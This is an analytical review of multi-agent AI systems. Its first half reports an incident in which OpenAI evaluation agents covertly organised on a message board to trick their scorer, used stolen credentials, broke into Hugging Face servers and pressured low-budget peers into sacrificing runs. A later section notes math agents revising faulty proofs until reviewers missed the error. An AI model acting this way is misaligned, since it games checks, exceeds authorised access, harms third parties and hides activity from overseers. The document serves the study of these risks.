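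On 9 July, agents near the end of their budgets began arranging for information to reach the board after they submitted. A few succeeded, but METR found that these early messages usually showed only that something had read the agent's flag. The effort died down until the founder's successor made it a priority and assigned other agents to recruit volunteers. None of the attempts on 10 July seems to have worked. Early on 11 July, after at least half a dozen agents had helped prepare the test, one volunteer's submission sent back the first part of the command that ran the scorer. Later agents used this to design more precise tests.

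Under the evaluation's rules, this was a real coordination gain, because both baselines would have scored zero however clever or persistent the agents were. In principle, though, two agents would have been enough, one to submit and one to read the result.

The agents also never seem to have learned whether the scorer had passed or failed a volunteer's test. They ideally wanted a test to show this, and it would have helped them most. If a volunteer had submitted one of the flags the agents had worked out, and the agents had learned that it passed, they would have had good evidence that they did not need to deceive the scorer. METR describes no case in which this happened, although it could not determine how the last and most ambitious test turned out.

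Other experiments in which an agent risked its own run helped the group for a similar reason. In one, an agent with little budget left volunteered to try something that might either reset its computer or end its run for good. The test ended its run, and it never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents became increasingly worried and then warned everyone not to repeat the test, so the group still learned from it.

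The agents used several of these experiments to test whether a program they were supposed to attack would come back as an easier version if they took it down. If the experiment failed, the volunteer would almost certainly lose its task. METR never saw the idea work and thinks it may have had no basis at all. The experiments required a group, but that did not make them useful.

Volunteers were easier to find because many agents had seen the flag the group had worked out for their task and believed this had already disqualified them. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before writing "Sacrifice rational." The check they feared did not exist, so some of these agents may have given up tasks they could have passed.

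### How much the coordination helped

METR had no single-agent comparison, and it drew up its list of milestones afterwards from what the group had done. A lone agent might never have attempted most of them, since it could have passed just by working out its flag and submitting it.

By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That may be a fair description of the break-in, but the agents did not achieve the purpose behind it. METR found that the agents' interest in Hugging Face declined partly because the attack had produced nothing that helped them trick the scorer. The mass shutdown on 12 July cut off many agents before they could submit anything, so it is unclear how far they would have got with more time.

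Agents passed on mistakes as well as discoveries. The founder mistakenly told its successor that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags, and the successor built its projects around that belief. Hundreds of other agents did not correct the error, probably in part because nearly all of them ran on the same model and many relied on the same paper. Another agent wrongly predicted a wave of resets and persuaded others to run their experiments earlier to avoid it. These cases fit METR's caution that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

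The investigators also had to use AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the investigators, describes the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

These doubts weaken METR's claim about the large projects, such as building the easier programs, much more than its claim about the experiments. METR judged the projects mainly by how much work they took, and a single agent with enough time and good notes might have done that work.

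### How alarming was it?

Ajeya Cotra, another of the METR investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or several working under one. Writing in a personal capacity, she said that, compared with the cheating by AI agents that was publicly known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She cites the number of agents, projects that outlasted individual runs, and the agents' willingness to give up their own tasks. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to establish a hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months, but she does not predict that a takeover will follow that quickly.

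Her argument is mainly about what agents were willing to attempt together. It would apply even if one very long run could have reached the same milestones, because a company would still have to deal with hundreds of agents that had abandoned their instructions for a shared project.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and received messages that drew them away from their instructions. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding product. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but the finding is a reasonable argument against assuming that such groups will form everywhere. It is not evidence about what a group could do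 once it had formed. OpenAI still takes the danger seriously, and ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the company as calling the incident a "warning shot for us and the world".

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, gave a milder interpretation. He told Fortune in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been exploring what it could do. The same article suggests that the models may not have regarded their behaviour as cheating. METR's later findings support Carreira's claim better than the suggestion about cheating. At least one agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, but agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and very few held back for that reason.

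Some of the criticism concerns the investigation itself. OpenAI set its terms and limited its scope, as The Indian Express points out. METR studied almost nothing from before 7 July, and the scope excluded the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR therefore cannot rule out that agents later succeeded in rewriting their past records, one of the goals they had not achieved by then.

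## How did agents meant to be isolated organise joint work?

The agent that founded the message board wanted help with one task that seemed impossible. Less than five days later, agents on the board had project owners, recruiters, a system of vetoes and signed orders. The agents improvised this organisation, which nobody at OpenAI had designed, and some parts worked much better than others.

### From a request for help to a division of labour

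The founder's first message was so terse that METR would have expected other agents to struggle with it. They replied anyway, and within six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. The founder apparently did not realise that its post had inspired the others, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. The board grew much larger on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches of agents.

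On the first evening, agents mainly asked questions and requested help. Some agents with the same task formed teams to solve it or cheat on it. Larger projects followed because agents with different tasks all wanted a pass from the same scorer, so a general way to deceive it would help them all, whatever software they had to attack. According to OpenAI, some agents then looked for weaknesses to exploit, some searched for credentials, and others concentrated on communication.

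METR sorted about 70,300 of the messages by type. Roughly 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and only 5% were plans, assignments, holds or other attempts to direct the work. The true share of directions is probably higher, because METR sorted messages by how they began, so an assignment that began like a reply would count as information.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

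When the founder's successor arrived on 9 July, it asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit. The founder sent the notes but kept working, and later tested methods that other agents had developed in the meantime.

The successor soon concluded that too many agents were duplicating each other's work and that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself. In an early assignment, it told another agent which part of a problem to take, which parts to leave to others, and where to report. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to other agents.

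The successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators took over. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The agents may not have carried out all the work they received.

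By these figures, the successor was very influential but did not command the other agents. Others sent around nine-tenths of the assignments, and the successor was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the evaluation, and it seems to have lost interest when they found none. Putting an agent in charge of a problem did not guarantee progress either. The successor chose one to study why the agents' computers kept resetting, and that agent tried many approaches with almost no success.

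Agents seem to have become coordinators because they had something the others needed. The successor had the founder's notes and a large budget. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers was an important coordinator of the attack. When it asked the others to hold off while it prepared the next step, OpenAI found agents reasoning that they should wait until that agent gave permission.

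### Recruiters and volunteers

Self-risking experiments needed an agent willing to bear the whole burden of a test whose results would mostly benefit others. The successor often assigned an agent with plenty of budget left to find one. This recruiter looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and tried to persuade them to volunteer, and the group kept the results of the experiment.

Recruiters looked for agents with little chance of passing their own tasks, because those agents gave up the least by volunteering. Suppose 300 agents can use a result, and it raises each one's chance of passing by one percentage point. The group gains three passes on average, while a volunteer with a 10% chance of passing its own task gives up a tenth of a pass. The volunteer gets nothing in return, so volunteering makes sense only if it cares at least one-thirtieth as much about another agent's pass as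 about its own. If it had a 90% chance of passing, it would have to care at least three-tenths as much.

Recruiters pressured volunteers by appealing to the volunteers' belief that they were already disqualified. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the information would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness was a reason to go ahead. It ended with "We'll honor." METR did not confirm that the agent ran the experiment.

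In another case, an agent approved an experiment on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath", a computer-game term for permanent death. The volunteer, which also believed it was disqualified, decided to go ahead.

Recruiters apparently had no way to punish a refusal, and some agents put their own tasks first. The agent that came up with one kind of experiment prepared its own version but removed it minutes before submitting its work, because it had decided that the risk to its task outweighed what the others might learn.

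Joint experiments may have caused some agents to stop running. On the evening of 9 July, one agent warned the others to stop a series of experiments because the volunteers had all gone quiet. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiments caused the stoppages.

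### Conventions and how they failed

Within hours of the first message, agents had settled on ways to identify themselves, label questions and results, and address replies. By the next morning they were also sharing files, which they had to split into many small pieces.

Other conventions, such as personal mailboxes, took longer to spread. An agent created the first known mailbox on the evening of 9 July because the main list of messages had become too long. It announced the mailbox, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent created one for the same reason, apparently without knowing of the first. It waited roughly another five hours for a message from the agent it most wanted to hear from. A few hours after that, a third agent looked at someone else's mailbox, reasoned that a mailbox would be easier to read than the full list, and made its own, which eventually held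 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted about 19,500 messages to mailboxes.

Agents also named owners for shared resources and used words such as "HOLD", "STOP" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to change it. The file disappeared while the owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy, but restoring it would break the rule, so the teammate first looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation. It then announced a countdown to give the others a chance to object, and restored the file when none did. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and took charge of the file again.

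This worked because the others had time to respond. Another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as consent. Holds also depended on the agents' willingness to observe them. One agent discovered that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, so the program it was about to run would do the wrong thing. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that its peers' programs were blocking a queue and that the peers had ignored its requests to pause.

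The agents had similar trouble with predictions. On 9 July, after a few computers had reset, one agent announced that the resets followed a regular schedule and told a team to prepare for the next. Others quickly pointed out that it was wrong. The agent whose later forecast led others to rush their experiments made much the same mistake, extrapolating from the interval between two waves of resets. By then some agents were building automatic logs of reset times, which gave the group better evidence than guesswork. The agents could easily check a forecast that gave a time, but they had no comparable check on their mistaken belief about the scorer, which lasted much longer.

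Anyone could post under any name, so identity also became a problem. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent by mistake, and set off an action that nobody wanted. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents considered signing their messages because they suspected an impostor, and METR found that they did so. A coordinator announced that future orders to proceed would need a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In a little over two hours, at least 19 agents published the information needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

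A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent but not who that agent was, because the scheme accepted whatever name an agent claimed when it started signing. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents used the board's rules to decide what they were allowed to do. One that had obtained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that it was free to test what they gave access to, because there were no holds and the board had not prohibited it. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that its next step against Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

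The same rules could also restrain an agent. One that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. The veto shows that the convention could work, but it doesn't show that the group had good judgement, since both agents were part of a group that was breaking into other people's systems.

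### Why the agents cooperated

The motives METR found among the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour suggest that they joined mainly because of a common problem. An agent could have several motives, so the counts for each motive add up to more than 100.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
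| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The AI system that did the labelling had to choose one main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Most of these agents could therefore expect to gain something for themselves, and three-quarters joined with no sign of following an assignment or an agreed division of labour, so this large joint attack needed much less leadership than its size suggests.

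But the figure of 21 probably understates how much the agents cared about helping each other, because it covers only the decision to join the attack. When agents shared information in their ordinary use of the board, doing so usually had no clear benefit to their own tasks. One reasoned that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to others with deadlines. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly, and METR did not notice any using others' work without contributing, although agents preferred projects that would also help them.

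The agents shared a problem, which explains why they pooled information but not why some gave up their own chance of a pass. The forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* attributes the whole episode, including the pressure to volunteer, to an extremely narrow focus on satisfying the grader. That fits the agents' obsession with the scorer, but it fits the volunteers less well unless they believed they had already failed or counted other agents' passes as a kind of success. As the calculation above suggests, an agent that expected to fail would have needed only a little concern for others to volunteer. It is harder to explain this way why the agent with a very large budget agreed, after hesitating, to sacrifice it, though that agent too had come to think its own chances might be close to zero.

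Similarity between the agents may have made cooperation easier. METR suggests that agents understood each other's cryptic messages because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This could also help explain why two of them invented the same mailbox. Yet copies of one model still ignored each other's holds and overwrote each other's work. Agents also did not have to be copies of the research model to take part. About a tenth of the transcripts in the main set the investigators received came from GPT-5.6 Sol, though that model may share much of its training with the research model.

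The research model's training had included teamwork, so another forum post, *Liquid intelligence*, is only partly right that the agents seem to have acted for a collective without any training to do so. The post argues that their willingness to cooperate therefore needs an explanation. OpenAI believes that the habit of teamwork spread from training to situations in which agents were supposed to work alone. That might also explain why agents followed requests from strangers on the board, since in legitimate teamwork a request from another agent is often an instruction. Such teamwork is not unusual. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says he was "not so surprised", because agents increasingly collaborate. His company's site lets people add their agents to groups that coordinate on a shared board.

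The research model's history supports the explanation from training. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note asking others to upload it, although it doubted that this would work. Agents wrote other notes as external memory for themselves, and agents that found these notes realised they could communicate in the same place. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that restarted the board in July had also trained while the earlier board existed. The old messages were gone by then, so any habit these agents brought with them must have come from training.

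It is still unclear which part of the training mattered. A rise during training could come from practice with teammates, from rewards for solving tasks with improvised help, or from the model becoming better at finding ways to communicate. Learning to work with others on a shared task also differs from giving up your own task to help agents with a different one. Giving the same impossible tasks to copies of the model trained with and without teammates would help separate these possibilities.

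## Does a communicating swarm find more than separate agents?

The agents in the July case had to invent their own way of dividing up work. Developers who build groups of agents usually supply one, and they often choose tasks that split into many independent searches, such as looking for flaws in different files or facts on different websites. These tasks suit groups well because one agent's failure doesn't spoil the work of the rest. But separate agents can also search in parallel without communicating, so it isn't obvious that communication adds anything.

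### Forty-five agents and 15 software projects

Anthropic reported the most direct test in August 2026. Agents that search software for flaws usually run in parallel, each on its own project or file, and Anthropic scans open-source software this way. To see whether cooperation would help, it gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submitted flaw was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that could not communicate and told each to search a different section of the projects' core code.

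With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. The swarm also used more than four times as many tokens, so the number of flaws found per token is more informative than the totals.

| Method | Flaws found | Tokens (millions) | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm, all code | 266 | 27 | 9.9 |
| Swarm, core directories only | about 133 | 27 | about 4.9 |
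| Separate agents, core directories only | 21 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

Across all the code, the swarm found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents. But the swarm could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents. Excluding those flaws, the swarm's rate was about one and a half times that of the separate agents. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure.

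The figure of 4.9 may understate the swarm's rate in the core directories, because it divides the flaws found there by all the tokens, including those the swarm used elsewhere. If the swarm used half its tokens on other code, its rate in the core directories was about 9.9. But 21 flaws is a small sample. Even if both methods had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 4.9 and 3.2 in roughly one comparison in ten. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no advantage in the core directories to a threefold one.

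The difference in budget matters less than it might, because the swarm found new flaws at a roughly constant rate. After 6.5 million tokens, it would have found about 64, perhaps 32 of them in the core directories, compared with the separate agents' 21. It is harder to estimate how many the separate agents would have found with 27 million tokens. At their original rate, they would have found about 87, but if Anthropic had sent them back over the same code, they would probably have found fewer new flaws each time. Fresh code might have kept the rate up.

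Together, the two methods found 275 flaws, only 12 of which appeared on both lists. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary, but the separate agents used 6.5 million tokens and added only nine flaws that the swarm had missed. At its steady rate, the swarm would have found about 64 more with the same number of tokens. A second run of the swarm might also have found some of the nine.

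The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remained. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and checking what share of the marked fish appear in the next. Here the swarm found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. If its 133 flaws were also 57% of all those these agents could find in the core directories, the total was about 230. The true total is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, which inflates the overlap. With so many left, more searching would have found more flaws with or without a forum, so the experiment is a weak test of whether communication lets agents find flaws they could not find separately.

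### What the forum may have added

Anthropic mentions peer review and the arbiter only for the swarm, so the two sides' findings may also have been checked with different strictness. Anthropic reports no run in which the same 45 agents kept their freedom to roam, token budget and arbiter but had no forum, so its results cannot isolate the effect of communication.

Anthropic's description of the swarm gives some reason to expect a gain from communication. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. With a forum, one agent can build a tool and 44 others can use it, while separate agents would each have to build their own. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation and coordination will eventually dominate uncoordinated brute-force search. A developer could give separate agents tools and specialities in advance, but would first have to know which ones would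 be useful.

A forum might also stop agents from all searching in the same places, but not reliably. In another Anthropic experiment, each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive. The agents could have talked to each other and chosen different projects, but over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Without a forum, 45 agents free to search anywhere might duplicate even more work, unless each had its own section of the code.

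The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the forum. When the swarm ran on Claude Opus 4.8, it found 41 flaws instead of 266. This roughly 6.5-fold difference is not adjusted for the tokens each swarm used, but it is much larger than any advantage the forum is likely to have given in the core directories. The two effects may not be independent, because a stronger model may make better use of what its peers post.

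All of this concerns an easy form of cooperation, in which an agent that misses a flaw doesn't damage the others' work. Anthropic found coordination much harder in its game-building experiment, where agents depended on each other's code.

### Research teams on the web

The research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 applied the same idea to searching the web. Its 90.2% advantage over a single agent is probably the best-known result in favour of multi-agent systems, but it provides little evidence about communication between searchers, because the subagents could not coordinate with each other. The coordinator could not steer them once they had started, and it waited for each batch to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole system.

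Nearly all the coordination therefore had to go into the initial instructions. When the coordinator just told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. In response, Anthropic's engineers set part of the division of labour themselves by writing rules into the prompt: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

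Anthropic did not report an equal-budget comparison. Its usage figures show that a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so either of the two baselines would have needed about four times a single agent's usual budget. In the company's analysis of BrowseComp, token use explained most of the variation in performance, which suggests that either baseline would have closed part of the gap. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variation. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

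Anthropic measured the 90% gain on an internal test, although Meiklejohn lists it as a BrowseComp result. The gain therefore can't be compared with other systems' BrowseComp scores.

### Moonshot's trained coordinators

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has gone further and trained a model to coordinate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the company's Kimi Team, describes how a coordinator learned by trial and error when to create subagents and what to ask of them. The subagents were earlier saved versions of the model, and they did not change during this training. The reward had three parts:

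r = λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish) + r(performance)

The first term rewards the coordinator for creating subagents, because otherwise it could end up doing everything itself. The middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete, because the coordinator could earn the first reward by starting lots of subagents with nothing useful to do. The last term rewards a good final result. The researchers gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the final result was rewarded.

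The researchers tested the swarm on BrowseComp and on WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts from many sources. They also tested it on in-house tasks they had designed to reward parallel work, such as bulk downloads and reading more than 100 documents.

| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
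| In-house tasks | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

Much of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp came from a restriction on the single agent. Its context window held 256,000 tokens, and the researchers counted any task that overflowed the window as a failure. When they let the agent discard its history and continue, its score rose to 74.9, which cut the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. That remaining lead appears to come from one run of each system. A single agent that kept good notes instead of discarding everything might have narrowed the gap further.

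Even the agent that clears its context is not an equal-budget baseline. On BrowseComp, the coordinator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could take 100. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the post announcing the model, gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. For both training and evaluation, the technical report limits "critical steps" instead of total work:

critical steps = Σₜ [S(main, t) + maxᵢ S(sub i, t)]

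The critical-step count adds, at each stage, the coordinator's steps to those of the subagent that takes the most. If a coordinator uses one step to start ten subagents and each of them takes 20 steps, the count is 21 critical steps, although the agents take 201 steps in all. The report's finding that the swarm needed far fewer critical steps than the agent that clears its context is therefore about time, not total work.

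The swarm did save a lot of time. On WideSearch, the single agent took about three times as long as the swarm to reach a score of 30%, and 4.5 times as long to reach 70%.

Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, gives far lower BrowseComp scores than the technical report, with 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for a swarm, probably because they come from a different model or set-up. The swarm on the help page doubles the single agent's score, while the one in the technical report adds less than a twentieth to the score of the agent that clears its context.

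In April 2026, Moonshot AI expanded the swarm to as many as 300 subagents. Its *Kimi K2.6* describes them working across 4,000 coordinated steps, apparently the total for all of them. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* instead gives 4,000 steps for each subagent, which would allow up to 300 times as much work. That article also lists a BrowseComp score of 83.2 for the new model. If that is the score of one agent, a single agent running the new model had beaten the previous model's swarm within about three months. The swarm now runs on a newer model, Kimi K3, according to KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here’s What I Found*.

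Comparisons across companies have the same weakness. *SwarmBench* tested ten models as coordinators on 400 tasks, without letting them use tools or answer by themselves. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, while the best single agent averaged 24.4. But the single agents ran on the smaller models that served as subagents, so the benchmark didn't test GPT-5.4 working alone.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as a coordinator and 23.8 alone, and on web search it scored 19.1 against 7.0. On bulk downloads, which should divide up as easily as any task, it did better alone, scoring 40.1 against 34.3 as a coordinator. Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of teamwork, because the coordinator could also hand work to other models. The researchers recorded the cost of each run but did not equalise costs. On several kinds of task, including web search, spending more did not necessarily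 improve the result.

The study also used a language model to grade how well coordinators split up tasks, assigned them and combined the results. Combining was the weakest skill overall, especially in web search and writing long surveys. Even when a search is easy to divide among subagents, one agent still has to turn their findings into a single answer.

### Teams that do mathematics

Mathematical research can also be split into independent lines of attack. For example, one agent can try to prove a conjecture while another looks for a counterexample. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system built on this idea. The user agrees on a question with a project coordinator, which sets up several workstreams. Each workstream's coordinator assigns literature searches, programming and proofs to subagents. The agents share files and messages and record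 failed attempts so that later workstreams can learn from them. A workstream can finish only when all its reviewer agents approve its report.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its set of problems meant to resemble short research projects. Epoch entered the problems itself, so Google's developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), including three that no system had solved before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Google built the system on, had scored 19%. The 48% was a record in May 2026, but OpenAI has since reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of the tier.

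Zheng and colleagues credit the improvement over Gemini 3.1 Pro to parallel lines of investigation, compulsory review and better tools. The comparison can't show how much each of these contributed, or how much of the improvement came from extra computation. Epoch's usual software gives a model a Python interpreter and a strict token limit. Google's system used its own tools, had up to 48 hours for each problem and had no limit on tokens or model calls. The researchers acknowledge that it probably cost more to run, and they say the number of calls was comparable to that of a long AI-assisted programming session.

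Separate agents might have made up much of the difference. If each attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro had an independent 19% chance of solving any given problem, three attempts would produce at least one correct answer 47% of the time. Reaching 47% would actually take more attempts, perhaps many more, because the model surely has almost no chance on some problems. FrontierMath also accepts only one final answer, so separate agents would need a way to pick the right one. Careful review may help a team most in making that choice.

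On Google's internal set of 100 research problems, the system also did much better than one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro or to Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system that the group's subagents can use. On one problem, the system translated a question about tilings into a logic problem that standard software could solve. On another, it found the exact theorem it needed in the literature. One agent with the same tools might have done either. A combinatorics problem provides better evidence for the group, because reviewers caught errors similar to those the single models had made, and the workstream corrected them. But one agent could also use more computation to check its own work.

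The reviewers also caused problems. An agent that could not repair a faulty argument sometimes revised it until the reviewers no longer noticed the fault. The proof was still wrong, but its error was harder for people to find. In other cases, the cycle of revision and rejection never ended, and the reasoning became increasingly detached from reality. Approval by several agents is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially when they run on the same model.

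Review also contributed to the system's most striking success, on an open problem in group theory from the mathematician M. Lackenby. The system set up one workstream to prove the statement and another to disprove it. One workstream's coordinator was ready to stop at a weaker result when a reviewer agent spotted a method that could prove the full statement. This exchange between agents produced the decisive idea, but the resulting draft still had a gap, which Lackenby saw how to fill.

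Another user, S. Rezchikov, obtained a lemma that other AI systems had failed to prove when given the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues caution against concluding much from this, because nobody ran repeated attempts under controlled conditions.

*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) reports ten solved problems from a two-month deployment of a different system, including a question by Katz about generalised Airy operators. One of the system's agents manages a knowledge base, another writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a third writes them in Lean 4, a language whose software checks every step. This software rejects faulty steps that an agent might persuade a reviewer to accept, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. The proofs may well be sound, but the list of solved problems doesn't show how many one agent would have solved in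 two months with the same tools and human feedback.

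## What have teams of agents built over hours, days or weeks?

Unlike agents searching separately for flaws, agents writing a large program work on parts that depend on one another, so one agent's change can break code that another has already finished. Three projects from 2026 show that teams of agents can write very large programs despite this. None had a proper baseline, but the engineers in charge described the work in enough detail to judge roughly what one agent might have done with more time.

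### A compiler from 16 agents

A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write one for the programming language C, as he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks without internet access. In nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

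The team had no coordinator and no forum. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file named after it to the shared version. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that tracks changes made the second agent choose a different one. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared version. A new session then began with an empty context and used notes left by earlier sessions to learn where the project stood.

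This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no more use than one. Carlini solved this with a new test, which compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the selected files. Each agent could now look for a different bug in a different part of the kernel.

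The agents needed some human help, as the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) indicates. They chose their own tasks, but Carlini found the way to divide the hardest one. He spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, and he gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code. When new features kept breaking old ones near the end, he added stricter automatic checks.

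The compiler can build a working Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The compiler also has serious defects. It relies on GCC for the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, and the agents had not finished the tools that turn its output into a complete program. Even with every optimisation on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because their repairs kept breaking something else.

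### Cursor's browser

Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, had hundreds of agents work on a web browser for close to a week. They wrote over a million lines of code. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that Lin later put the peak at about 2,000 agents, with around 300 on each machine. Cursor has said that its agents used trillions of tokens, but it hasn't published the cost in dollars.

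In the first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents often held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Removing the locks made the system more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

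Carlini's agents also claimed tasks through files, apparently without this trouble, probably because each task had its own file. An agent that found one task taken could pick another instead of waiting.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes Cursor's final design, a hierarchy of planners and workers. A planner divides the project into tasks and can hand a large area to a subplanner, which does the same. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, then reports to the planner that assigned the task. Workers never communicate with each other. Lin also tried an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

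At its peak, this system saved about 1,000 changes an hour, partly because Cursor let agents save code with small errors. When every change had to be correct, one mistake could stall the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, and concludes that such a system needs a final clean-up before release.

The code that Cursor first published seems to have lacked one. In mid-January, emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) pointed out that the automatic checks were failing, that people who tried to build the browser had reported dozens of compiler errors, and that agents' changes had been merged anyway. A week later, Willison tried the browser and found it usable on real pages. In a demonstration it loaded Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and with JavaScript switched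 off. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, similarly wrote that it "kind of works", as quoted in Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

The agents were supposed to write the browser from scratch, but they used more outside code than Lin had intended. They used an existing library for part of the page layout. One agent needed a JavaScript engine before the agents building one had finished, so it added an existing one. Lin blames his instructions, which set no rule about using outside code.

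People could stop a run once it had started, but they couldn't steer it. But between runs, Lin rewrote the instructions and redesigned the system several times, so "no human help" describes the week of coding better than the whole project.

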